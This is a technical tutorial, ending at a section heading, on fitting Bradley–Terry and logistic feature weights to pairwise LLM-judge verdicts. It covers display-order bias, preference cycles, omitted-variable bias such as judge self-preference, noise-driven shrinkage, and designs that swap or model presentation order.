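# Fitting feature weights to pairwise LLM judges: order effects, preference cycles, self-preference and unstable verdicts

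## What fitted weights are and what they assume about a judge

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots, grade essays and produce training data, mostly on open-ended tasks that have no answer key. Those tasks would otherwise need human raters, who are slower and cost more. A verdict is the judge's answer on one call about one pair shown in one order.

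Thousands of verdicts show which responses won but not why. People therefore try to summarise a judge as a short list of weights on what it rewards or penalises, such as a large weight on correctness, a smaller one on length and a negative one on hedging. One motive is auditing. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, argue that anyone who delegates a decision to a language model, such as ranking cover letters for a job, should be able to see what the model rewards. Another motive is to find preferences that nobody thought to test for. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that GPT-5.1 marks down legal advice that urges people to call the police or file a lawsuit, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours refusals of sensitive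 requests more than human raters do. A third motive is to adjust the evaluation. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, point out that once the weights are explicit, an operator can change them to suit a different evaluation standard without changing the language model.

### From verdicts to weights

The analyst starts by measuring features of each response. A program can count words, but most other features need a reader, usually another language model. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to score responses on 13 features, including factuality and readability, and also used length. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith found features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a long vector of numbers into a few active components, on the differences between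 numerical representations of the two responses. They then had a language model describe each component in words.

Next comes a subtraction. If response A scores 4 on correctness and response B scores 3, the feature difference is 1. A logistic regression then finds the weights that make the observed verdicts most probable under this formula:

P(A preferred) = σ(w · (f(A) − f(B)))

Here f(A) is the list of A's feature values and w is the list of weights. The dot multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the products. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total, which can be any number, into a probability. Go and colleagues use this formula after rescaling every feature to mean zero and variance one, but they fit it to human choices, not a judge's.

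Suppose a judge's weights are 1.5 per point of correctness and 0.4 per hundred words. Response A has 4 points and 150 words, and response B has 3 points and 400 words. A's extra point adds 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the weighted sum, and its 250 fewer words subtract 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, leaving 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the judge should pick A on 62% of calls.

The sum of 0.5 is the log-odds of the judge preferring A. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of preferring a response divided by the probability of not preferring it. Here the odds are 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.65 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Nearly all the algebra below uses log-odds because the weights add on that scale.

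The weights summarise what the judge does, not how the network computes its answer. Cao and colleagues say of their own fit that a good linear summary does not imply that the judge adds up attributes, and that the judge may weigh them differently from one query to the next. For example, a positive weight on length could come from a judge that responds to detail and not to length itself.

### The Bradley–Terry model

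Statisticians had a model for pairwise choices long before there were language models. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength π and sets the probability that A beats B at π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)). Write s for the logarithm of π, and the log-odds become a simple difference:

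log-odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B)

Each response has one score, estimated from the data alone. Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same if 10 is added to every score. The analyst has to set the scale's zero point by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

The weighted sum is the special case in which the scores are computed from features. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) calls this the structured model and traces it to a 1973 proposal by Springall. If s(A) = w · f(A) and s(B) = w · f(B), the difference of scores is w · (f(A) − f(B)), the formula above. The invented responses have scores of 6.6 and 6.1.

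This restriction is nearly necessary for judge data. The usual dataset has one pair of responses per prompt, and neither response appears in any other pair. Free scores would be useless there because nothing would link one pair to the next, and a single verdict for A would push the estimated gap between A and B to infinity. Features link the pairs because a given difference, such as a hundred extra words, counts the same on every prompt.

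The price is that two responses with identical features must get identical scores, even if the judge picks the same one every time. How high that price is depends on the features. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how well 32 features predicted the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. The method that gave the most readable features, 18 of the 32, scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Features taken from a neural network trained on the verdicts themselves scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 could be put into words reliably. So a readable list can miss a good deal of what moves a judge. (They had removed prompts with one objectively correct answer, and a list that includes correctness may well do better on those.)

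Regression on judge verdicts became well known as a way to correct a leaderboard. AlpacaEval compared chatbots with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the judge favored long answers. The baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give detail. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a logistic regression with terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. This narrowed the baseline's range to 41.9% to 51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The length weight was fitted only so that the effect of length could be removed. Studies that use the weights to describe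 the judge need more from the same regression than this correction did.

### What the formula requires of the judge

Fitted weights rest on four assumptions. Two of them, indifference to display order and additive structure, follow from the algebra.

Swapping A and B in the formula changes the sign of every feature difference, so the log-odds go from 0.5 to −0.5 and the probability of choosing A goes from 62% to 38%. If A and B are only labels, both probabilities describe the same preference. But if A means "the response in the first slot", the formula assumes that display order doesn't affect the judge, and no choice of weights can represent a preference for the first slot. The invented judge must then pick the more correct response 62% of the time in either slot, and must split evenly between two copies of the same text.

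A constant added to the weighted sum can represent a judge's preference for the response shown first or second. Sports statisticians use such a term for home advantage, and both Arnaudo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues include a constant in their models of judges. The constant can measure an order effect only if the data record which response came first. It must also be added outside the two responses' scores, because a constant inside each score cancels when one score is subtracted from the other and so, as Cattelan notes, cannot be estimated from the data. Dubois and colleagues checked that their regression gives 50% for identical inputs and complementary probabilities when the chatbot and the baseline are swapped. This swap does not test the effect of display order, which AlpacaEval handled by randomising the order.

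Additive structure concerns three responses at a time. Write L(A, B) for the log-odds of A over B. Then

L(A, B) + L(B, C) = w · (f(A) − f(B)) + w · (f(B) − f(C)) = w · (f(A) − f(C)) = L(A, C)

because f(B) cancels. Let C be a response with 2 points of correctness and 300 words. B beats C with log-odds 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, or 87%. A beats C with log-odds 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4, or 92%. And 0.5 + 1.9 is indeed 2.4.

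Conversely, Hamilton and colleagues, following a 1955 argument by Good, derive the whole Bradley–Terry model from the requirement that log-odds add along chains. For a chain that stays at A, this rule gives L(A, A) + L(A, A) = L(A, A), so L(A, A) = 0. For a chain from A to B and back, it gives L(A, B) + L(B, A) = 0, which is the swap rule. If we choose any response R as a reference and define the score of X as s(X) = L(X, R), then L(A, B) = L(A, R) + L(R, B) = s(A) − s(B). A judge therefore has a score for each response exactly when its log-odds add up, so testing whether they add up also tests whether the scores exist.

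This is a stricter demand than it may look. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in each case, they multiply to 49 to 9, and the model allows one value only for A against C: 84%. A judge that picks A over C 60% of the time has no cycle, since A still beats B, B beats C and A beats C. It breaks the model all the same. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures such a failure as the distance between the true log-odds and the log-odds under Bradley–Terry, here 0.41 − 1.69, or about −1.3. Only when A's share against C drops below 50% do the preferences form a cycle, and then no ranking of the three responses fits them. Cattelan mentions one way this can come about systematically: the objects have more than one aspect of interest, and different aspects prevail in different comparisons.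 (A technique called Hodge decomposition splits a whole table of log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder.)

Some published regressions on judge verdicts use features that break additivity however the judge behaves: the contributions from comparing A with B and B with C need not sum to the contribution from comparing A with C. Length-controlled AlpacaEval passes the difference in length through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. Swapping the responses still reverses the term's sign, but two steps of one standard deviation each contribute 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52 times the weight, while a single step of the same total distance contributes 0.96. This does no harm on a leaderboard that compares every chatbot with the same baseline, because comparisons are never chained. Additivity also fails when the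 analyst asks a model which of two responses is clearer, as Cao and colleagues do, and codes the answer as +1, 0 or −1. If the model finds A clearer than B, B clearer than C and A clearer than C, each comparison is coded +1, so the two steps sum to 2 but the direct comparison gives 1. Scoring each response separately and then subtracting the scores avoids the problem.

### What the formula requires of the data

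If a judge responds to something the regression omits, and that omitted variable is correlated with a measured feature, the measured feature's fitted weight will include part of the omitted effect. Authorship is a likely example. Suppose a judge adds 1.0 to the log-odds of responses from its own model family, and that family tends to write long answers. Authorship is coded +1 if only response A comes from the judge's family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise, and it rises by 0.3 on average for each hundred words by which A is longer than B. Mood's *Logistic Regression*, a 2009 article for sociologists, gives the formula for the resulting bias. Apart from a shrinkage that the next part explains, the fitted length weight is the true weight plus the omitted effect times that slope. A true weight of 0.4 comes out near 0.7. A true weight of −0.2 comes out near +0.1, so the analyst reports that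 the judge likes length when it in fact dislikes it. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

The remaining assumption is that the probability of each verdict depends on the pair and stays fixed while the data are collected. If the provider updates the model halfway through, or the analyst rewords the judging prompt, the verdicts come from two sets of probabilities and the fitted weights describe a mixture of them. The standard calculation of uncertainty also treats verdicts as independent. Cattelan doubts this even for people who make many comparisons in a row, and ten verdicts about one prompt carry less information than ten verdicts about ten prompts.

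A judge run without sampling randomness may return the same verdict every time, so the probability that A wins any single pair is 0 or 1. The regression still works, but its probabilities then describe how often A wins across pairs with similar feature differences. Verdicts vary across those pairs because the pairs also differ in ways the features leave out.

### Size, ratio and sign

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the weights. A weight of 1.5 on correctness can support a claim about size, that one more point of correctness raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match to σ(1.5), or 82%. Compared with the weight of 0.4 on length, it can support a claim about a ratio, that one point of correctness is worth 375 extra words. Or it may support only a claim about sign or ranking, that the judge rewards correctness and rewards it more than length.

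The size of a weight is its most fragile property, because logistic regression measures it relative to the judge's noise. The model treats each verdict as the result of a hidden total, which is the sum of the weighted feature differences and random noise, and A wins if the total is above zero. The noise covers both variation from call to call and every influence that the feature list omits. Since we observe only which side of zero the total falls on, doubling both the weights and the noise would give the same verdicts. By convention, the regression assumes noise with a variance of 3.29, that of the standard logistic distribution. In Mood's derivation, the fitted weight is therefore the true weight divided by the true scale of the noise. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes the same point about choice models, where only the product of scale and coefficient is identified. As the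 noise grows without limit, every option becomes equally likely, whatever the coefficients are.

If the invented judge's noise doubles, its fitted weights fall from 1.5 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.2. An extra point of correctness then raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match to 68%, down from 82% before. A point of correctness is still worth 375 extra words, and both weights are still positive.

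Omitted influences also bias the fitted weights when they are unrelated to the measured features, which does not happen in linear regression. Mood simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 cases in which the true coefficient was 1, and left out a second, unrelated variable. The average estimate was 0.95 when the omitted effect was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1, and 0.61 when it was 2. This shrinking towards zero is called attenuation. Mood adds that unrelated omitted influences do not prevent conclusions about the direction of an effect, or about which variable in a model has the larger effect. Omitted influences that are correlated with a feature, like authorship in the example above, can distort the size, ratio and sign of the weights.

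Comparing the size of weights across judges is therefore risky. A judge with a weight of 0.75 on correctness may give correctness half as much importance as a judge with 1.5, or it may have the same priorities and more noise. The same problem arises when comparing two fits to one judge with different feature lists, because the longer list leaves less variation to count as noise. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that gives each judge its own slope on a shared set of scores. Such models have to fix one judge's slope at 1, because doubling all the scores and halving all the slopes changes no prediction.

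Ratios of weights survive a change in noise, but they are unstable when the denominator is small. If the length weight could as easily be 0.2 as 0.4, one point of correctness is worth anything from 375 to 750 words. Correlated features also make the ratios less reliable. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) regressed models' choices among names and numbers on traits such as length, an initial vowel and being presented first. It warns that the fit may move weight from one feature to a more predictive one that is highly correlated with it. If long responses are nearly always the detailed ones, we can estimate the combined effect of length and detail much better than the separate effect of each.

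The ranking of features by weight also depends on their units. Analysts commonly rescale features, as Go and colleagues did, so that a weight refers to one standard deviation of the feature in that dataset. In a collection where correctness has a standard deviation of half a point and length has one of 250 words, the invented judge's rescaled weights are 0.75 for correctness and 1.0 for length, so length ranks first. If the standard deviation of length is only 100 words, its weight falls to 0.4 and correctness ranks first, though the judge has not changed. Cao and colleagues, with 87 attributes in the fit, find that Gemma-4-31B puts more weight on following instructions than on correctness, but this ranking likewise depends on the response pairs the judge saw as well as on the judge.

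## Collecting verdicts in both orders and measuring the order effect

An analyst can detect a judge's preference for one slot only by varying the display order and recording it. The analyst can show each pair in a fixed order, a random order or both orders.

Using a fixed order, such as always putting the baseline model first, takes one call per pair, but it cannot separate a preference for the first slot from a preference for the baseline. A baseline that wins 60% of its comparisons may write better answers, or it may win only because it comes first. A fixed order can also distort the feature weights. Suppose the invented judge, which gives correctness a weight of 1.5 per point and length a weight of 0.4 per hundred words, also adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If the first response is usually about 250 words longer, a regression without an order term can attribute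 most of that 0.5 to length, raising the length weight from 0.4 to about 0.6, since 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

Randomizing the order also takes one call per pair. A coin flip decides which response comes first, so position is unrelated to the features on average, and the regression can estimate one order term for the whole dataset. But each pair is judged only once, so nobody can tell how many verdicts would have changed in the other order, or which ones.

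Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals whether its choice changes, but doubles the number of calls. This is still cheap with a small judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a full run of 19,500 verdicts, covering 650 questions with 15 pairs each in both orders, costs less than $7 with a model that charges about $0.15 per million input tokens. A large model that reasons at length costs many times more. To save money, an analyst can show only a random subset of pairs in both orders. If the judge changes its choice on a quarter of 100 such pairs, the estimated rate of change has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

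In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited papers that use a language-model judge to compare AI systems and found that only 15.9% control the presentation order, one of the easier precautions.

### What to record

Each record needs the prompt, the response in each slot and the judge's raw answer. Judges usually answer "A" for the first slot and "B" for the second, so after a swap "A" refers to the response that was "B" before. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) translates every verdict back to the original response before comparing the two orders.

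Relabelling the winner as "A" can erase the record of which response the judge saw first. Many preference datasets have one column for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. If the analyst treats the chosen response as A, then A wins in every row. Without a constant in the weighted sum, the fitted weights don't change, because the formula gives a win the same probability whichever response is labelled A, so the mistake is easy to miss. But a constant added to the sum no longer measures an order effect, because A never loses and the regression pushes the constant towards infinity. A separate column, with +1 if A came first and −1 if A came second, preserves the order however the responses are labelled.

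The analyst also has to decide whether to let the judge call a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from forced choices how often a judge sees no difference. If a response wins 60% of forced choices, the judge may never see a tie, or it may find the two responses equal on half its calls and split the rest 60 to 40. Allowing ties complicates the fit, since logistic regression is built for two outcomes. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 21 judges in both orders and dropped the ties, which made up between 6.6% and 11.1% of verdicts on their three datasets. They point out that ties can depend on the order, in which case dropping them loses some of the order effect.

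### Net lean and swap disagreement

The net lean, D, is the probability of choosing the first slot minus the probability of choosing the second when the two responses are equally good. Real responses seldom are, but when every pair appears in both orders, each response occupies each slot once, so neither slot holds better responses overall. The share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices then gives the average lean over the pairs in the dataset.

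Swap disagreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different response when the analyst reverses the order. If ties are not allowed, picking a different response means picking the same slot twice. Let p be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times, and q the share on which it picks the second slot both times. On the remaining pairs it picks the same response twice, which adds one choice of each slot and cancels. So

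net lean = p − q

swap disagreement = p + q

If a judge always picks the first slot on half the pairs and always picks the second on the other half, then p = q = 0.5. Its net lean is zero because the two biases cancel in the average, but its swap disagreement is 100% because the slot decided every verdict.

Real judges show a milder version of this. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, the average position score was only +0.14, but the judges kept their verdicts after a swap in just 64.8% of comparisons. If that score is a net lean as defined above, the judges picked the first slot in both orders on about 25% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on about 11%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini had no significant overall lean, but it had a significant lean on 24 of the 29 questions. *AgentLens* (2026) reports only small aggregate effects from swapping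 the order in reviews of coding agents, but opposite leans on different tasks could produce the same result.

Swap disagreement also counts noise. A judge that picks at random on every call has no order effect, but its swap disagreement is 50%. That is also the highest rate to expect from a judge without an order effect, if its calls are independent and it must pick a winner. A rate well above 50% therefore shows an order effect, while a lower rate could come from order, noise or both. Repeating calls in one order measures the noise but not the order effect. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with itself on 83–87% of repeats in the same order, yet the win rates of human and AI edits shifted sharply when the order changed.

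When one response is known to be right and the judge's verdict changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is correct, so a single call on such a pair is no better than guessing on average. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges were 47–51% accurate on these pairs, compared with 60–69% on pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap. Verdicts collected in only one order can't be used to tell these two kinds of pair apart.

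### How large the effect is

Feng and colleagues built SAGE, a test of LLM judges that needs no human labels. It uses 650 questions from an existing benchmark and from real user conversations, with six answers to each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, the two orders gave conflicting verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The judges could call ties, and a win in one order with a tie in the other counts as a conflict, so these rates are not comparable with those from tests where the judge must pick a winner. With three possible verdicts, a judge with no order effect would be expected to conflict with itself through noise on at most two thirds of pairs. Llama3-8B-Instruct exceeded that limit, so noise alone cannot explain its rate.

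Anand measured the lean with a crossed design, in which every combination of conditions occurs. Each of twelve AI systems was compared with the same baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. Four judges each compared every pair twice in each order, for a total of 4,608 planned verdicts. This design lets the analyst estimate the effect of position alongside those of system, item and judge. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, a net lean of 0.086. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, so an evaluation that always shows the new system first could produce a typical published gain from order alone.

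The advantage varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of this variation is sampling error, because each system had at most 192 verdicts per order. If the verdicts are independent, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. The 25-point advantage is harder to explain by sampling error, and Anand concludes that the shift is not constant across systems, so it does not cancel when they are compared.

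Judges released in 2026 still show order effects. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models two plans for a machine-learning experiment. One came from a published paper and the other was a copy with one methodological flaw. The plans were about 1,050 words long, and the typical flaw changed 2% of the text. The models had to pick the sounder plan in each of 1,858 pairs, shown in both orders. The number of pairs a model got right in exactly one order gives its swap disagreement.

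| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | Swap disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 554 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 438 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 387 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 299 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% |

For Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models in the test, the published accuracies imply a rate of roughly 16–20%. All these rates are for hard pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders. When a model was right in only one order, the sound plan usually came first in that order, so most changed verdicts favoured the first slot. The correct choices were not mainly lucky guesses, since in 92% of Opus 4.6's changed pairs the reasoning behind the correct choice named the planted flaw and explained why it mattered.

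### What makes the effect larger

The best-documented cause of conflicting verdicts between the two orders is that the answers are close in quality. SAGE has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-4o-mini's on 16% and 50%. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites an earlier study by Shi and colleagues with the same result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shi's study found a significant effect of the quality gap but not of the difference in length.

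An order effect that is constant in log-odds can produce this pattern. The invented judge adds 0.5 for the first slot. If A beats B by 0.5 in log-odds, A wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If A beats C by 2.4, it wins 95% of the time when first and 87% when second. The same 0.5 therefore moves the close pair by 23 percentage points and the lopsided pair by 8. The higher rates on SAGE's hard set are thus not evidence that the order effect grows when responses are similar. Close pairs are also difficult for reasons other than order. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine-translation judges, found that order sensitivity did not fully explain their lower agreement with humans on hard cases.

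Close pairs matter for the fit because they show how the judge trades one feature against another. If one response is both more correct and longer, its win is weak evidence of how the judge weighs correctness against length. The ratio of the weights comes from pairs in which the features conflict and nearly balance, like A and B, where A has one more point of correctness and 250 fewer words. Evenly matched pairs also give logistic regression more information. The information a verdict provides about the weights is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that A wins, and this is about three times as large for a 62% favourite as for a 92% favourite. The verdicts that do most to determine the weights are therefore also the most exposed to display order. An analyst who avoids the order effect by collecting lopsided pairs loses much of the evidence about ratios.

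Order tends to affect weaker judges more. In *PRIMEAPE*, two small models had the largest position scores, Qwen2.5-7B at +0.48 and Llama-3.1-8B at +0.30. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, also found the largest position biases among small and cheap judges. There are many exceptions. On SAGE's hard set, Qwen3-4B gave conflicting verdicts less often than GPT-5-Chat (39% against 44%), and in *Tampered ML*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 30% of pairs, far fewer than the larger Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues fitted an order term to each of their 21 judges and found that the terms differed in sign as well as size, so a correction measured on one judge may make another worse.

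The type of task also matters, but its effect differs between judges. On SAGE's hard set, GPT-5-Chat's rate was 57% for following precise instructions and 29% for mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 50% for instructions and 65% for mathematics. What the judge is asked to compare can matter too. Across the judges in *PRIMEAPE*, the position score was +0.20 when they compared relevance and +0.06 when they compared naturalness.

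### Separating order from preference

The simplest model adds one order term to the weighted sum:

log-odds(A preferred) = w · (f(A) − f(B)) + b·z

Here z is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive b means the judge favours the first slot. For equally good responses, the net lean is 2σ(b) − 1, which is about 0.24 for the invented judge's b of 0.5.

Showing the judge the same pair in both orders lets us separate the order effect from its preference. Let d be the judge's preference for A over B apart from order, and let b be the effect of coming first. The log-odds of A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, so half their sum is d and half their difference is b. With only the first order, we learn d + b, and any value of b fits with a suitable d. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a model that also allows ties. A single verdict does not reveal log-odds,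 so in practice we estimate b from many swapped pairs.

Cai and colleagues work out exactly which other designs identify b, the order term, when each item has its own free score, as chatbots do on a leaderboard. The comparisons must link all the items and contain a loop, which is a path from item to item that returns to its start. Each step of the loop counts as +1 if the item it leaves came first in that comparison and −1 if it came second. The scores cancel around the loop, so the log-odds add up to b times the total count. The order term is therefore identified exactly when some loop has a nonzero total.

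Showing one pair in both orders is enough to measure the order effect, because the two comparisons form a loop with a count of 2. A leaderboard that always shows the baseline first can't measure it, because every loop has to return along comparisons already used, so each +1 is cancelled by a −1. The same problem occurs whenever one group is always shown before another, such as human edits before AI edits. In these cases, the order effect can't be distinguished from an advantage of the group shown first.

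A triangle of comparisons always passes, even if each pair appears in only one order, because three counts of +1 or −1 cannot add up to zero. But this relies on additive structure. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the log-odds around the triangle won't cancel even without an order effect, and the fit will wrongly attribute the difference to display order. Showing the same pair in both orders avoids this problem because it involves no third response.

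Most judge datasets have no triangles, but with a fixed list of features, b is still identified as long as the column of z values is not a weighted sum of the feature-difference columns. A random order meets this condition in practice. The condition fails if length is a feature and the first response is always exactly 250 words longer, because the length-difference column is then a multiple of the z column.

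Cai and colleagues also tested how much the order term matters. In simulations where one item of each pair came first 75% of the time, fits that ignored order effectively set b to zero and were off by 0.68 on average. With 20,000 verdicts, the fit with an order term was off by 0.04. They then took real verdicts from five order-sensitive judges and kept all of the verdicts in one order but only 5% of those in the other. The fit with order terms stayed stable, while a pooled fit without them became much worse at predicting human choices. This supports swapping only a subset of pairs, which requires fewer verdicts, at least for estimating b.

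One constant per judge is still a simplification, as the spread in Anand's data suggests. When Cai and colleagues let the simulated order effect vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the fitted constant rose to 0.11. That is about a sixth of the error from ignoring order, but the simulated variation was random and unrelated to the responses. If a real judge's order effect is stronger for long responses, for example, a single b will be too large for short pairs and too small for long ones. With verdicts in both orders, the analyst can estimate b separately for short and long pairs and compare the two values.

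## Removing the order effect: averaging, filtering or modelling it

Once a judge has seen every pair in both orders, the analyst can combine the two verdicts per pair in three ways, which use the same judge calls but produce different feature weights. Swap-averaging gives a response one point if it wins in both orders, half a point if the verdicts split, and nothing if it loses in both. Filtering keeps only the pairs on which both orders name the same winner. Modelling keeps every verdict and adds the order term b to the regression.

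Let u be the judge's preference for A over B apart from order, in log-odds. (The previous section called it d, which is easy to confuse with the net lean, D.) Suppose u = 1 and b = 1, and the judge compares 1,000 such pairs in both orders, each call independent of the others. A wins with probability σ(2) = 0.88 when it comes first and σ(0) = 0.50 when it comes second. The expected counts are:

| | A wins when second | B wins when A is second |
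|---|---|---|
| **A wins when first** | 440 | 440 |
| **B wins when A is first** | 60 | 60 |

Averaging gives A 440 points for its double wins and 250 for the 500 splits, for a share of 0.69, or 0.80 in log-odds. Filtering drops the splits and leaves 440 wins against 60 losses, or log-odds of 2. Modelling uses A's log-odds in each position, which are 2 when A is shown first and 0 when it is shown second. Half their sum is the true preference and half their difference is the true order effect, and both equal 1.

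### Why averaging shrinks the weights

Liu and colleagues derive the size of the shrinkage in the paper that introduces OSCAR. Averaged over the two orders, A's probability of winning is

m(u) = [σ(u + b) + σ(u − b)] / 2

At u = 0 the two terms sum to 1, so m is one half. Averaging therefore removes the lean itself: neither of two equally good responses gains from its slot. To find out what happens to a slight preference, we need the rate at which m rises as u moves away from zero. The slope of σ at any point x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is the same at b and at −b, so m rises at the rate σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). Near an even chance, log-odds change four times as fast as the probability. The log-odds of the averaged verdict therefore rise by

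4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) = 1 − (2σ(b) − 1)² = 1 − D²

for each unit of u, where D = 2σ(b) − 1 = tanh(b/2) is the net lean. Without an order effect, the rate would be 1.

If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, its net lean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and about 36% of the slope remains (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The rest is lost because position decides both verdicts on most close pairs, so each response gets half a point regardless of which is better.

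OSCAR's result is about the slope on a chatbot's score, but it applies to feature weights too. Since u is the weighted sum of the feature differences, anything that shrinks u shrinks every weight in it. For the invented judge, with b = 0.5 and D = 0.24, the weights shrink by only 6%, from 1.5 and 0.4 to about 1.41 and 0.38. Because D is squared, a mild lean has little effect, and a lean towards the second slot shrinks the weights as much as an equal lean towards the first.

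The factor 1 − D² holds for nearly equal responses, and the log-odds of lopsided pairs shrink less. With D = 0.8, a pair with u = 2.4 keeps about half its log-odds. Cai and colleagues show that the averaged probability is above one half exactly when u is above zero, so averaging never reverses a preference. But because the shrinkage is uneven, the averaged log-odds are not additive. If A beats B by u = 1 and B beats C by u = 1, a judge with D = 0.8 gives averaged log-odds of 0.39 for each step and 0.93 for A against C, instead of their sum, 0.78. Cai and colleagues prove that with any order effect, outside special cases, no set of scores reproduces the averaged probabilities for all three pairs among three responses. They note that the best approximation may still be close, and for b = 1 the discrepancy in this example is 0.07. Even so, a strict test of additivity on averaged data could fail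 a judge whose underlying preferences are perfectly additive.

An analyst can average the two verdicts by accident by entering them as separate rows and leaving out the order column. The regression then returns the same weights as it would for the averaged verdicts, because the feature differences are identical in both rows and only the total number of wins matters. Randomizing the order and judging each pair once gives the same shrunken weights on average.

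### Balanced and unbalanced orders

Balancing the two orders still helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues expand the error from leaving out a small order effect b into parts proportional to b and b². Showing each pair equally often in both orders cancels the first part. The second part is the shrinkage, since 1 − D² is approximately 1 − b²/4 when b is small.

Their example of an unbalanced design has a judge with a true slope of 1 and b = 1, and pairs whose quality gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. Without an order term, the fitted slope is 0.528. A balanced design with the same judge and gaps would give about 0.80, so the modest imbalance lowers the slope by a further 0.27, more than the 0.20 shrinkage that remains under balance. If the better response came first 60% of the time instead, the fitted slope would be about 1.08. An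 analyst who doesn't know the direction of the imbalance therefore can't tell whether the fitted slope is too low or too high.

Presentation order also has to be balanced within each judge and each comparison. It is not enough for long responses to come first and second equally often overall, because they could come first on one half of the prompts and second on the other half, where the judge's order bias is different.

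Collecting more verdicts does not remove the shrinkage. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) found a related problem in judges that score a batch of items in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, and all three were less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting another. Li and Ding then simulated such judges on two groups of items with equal average quality, one much more varied than the other. The usual method, which averages acceptance rates over random orders, named the more varied group as better in 83% of runs with 30 batches and 98% with 150, when the correct figure is 50%. A significance test's false alarm rate rose from 18% to 55%. These errors arose because the method averages probabilities, while quality adds on the log-odds scale. A model with terms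 for the sequence effects kept false alarms near 5% in its standard test. As with pairwise judges, ranking single items by their averages worked well if the leaders were far enough apart.

### What filtering does to the weights

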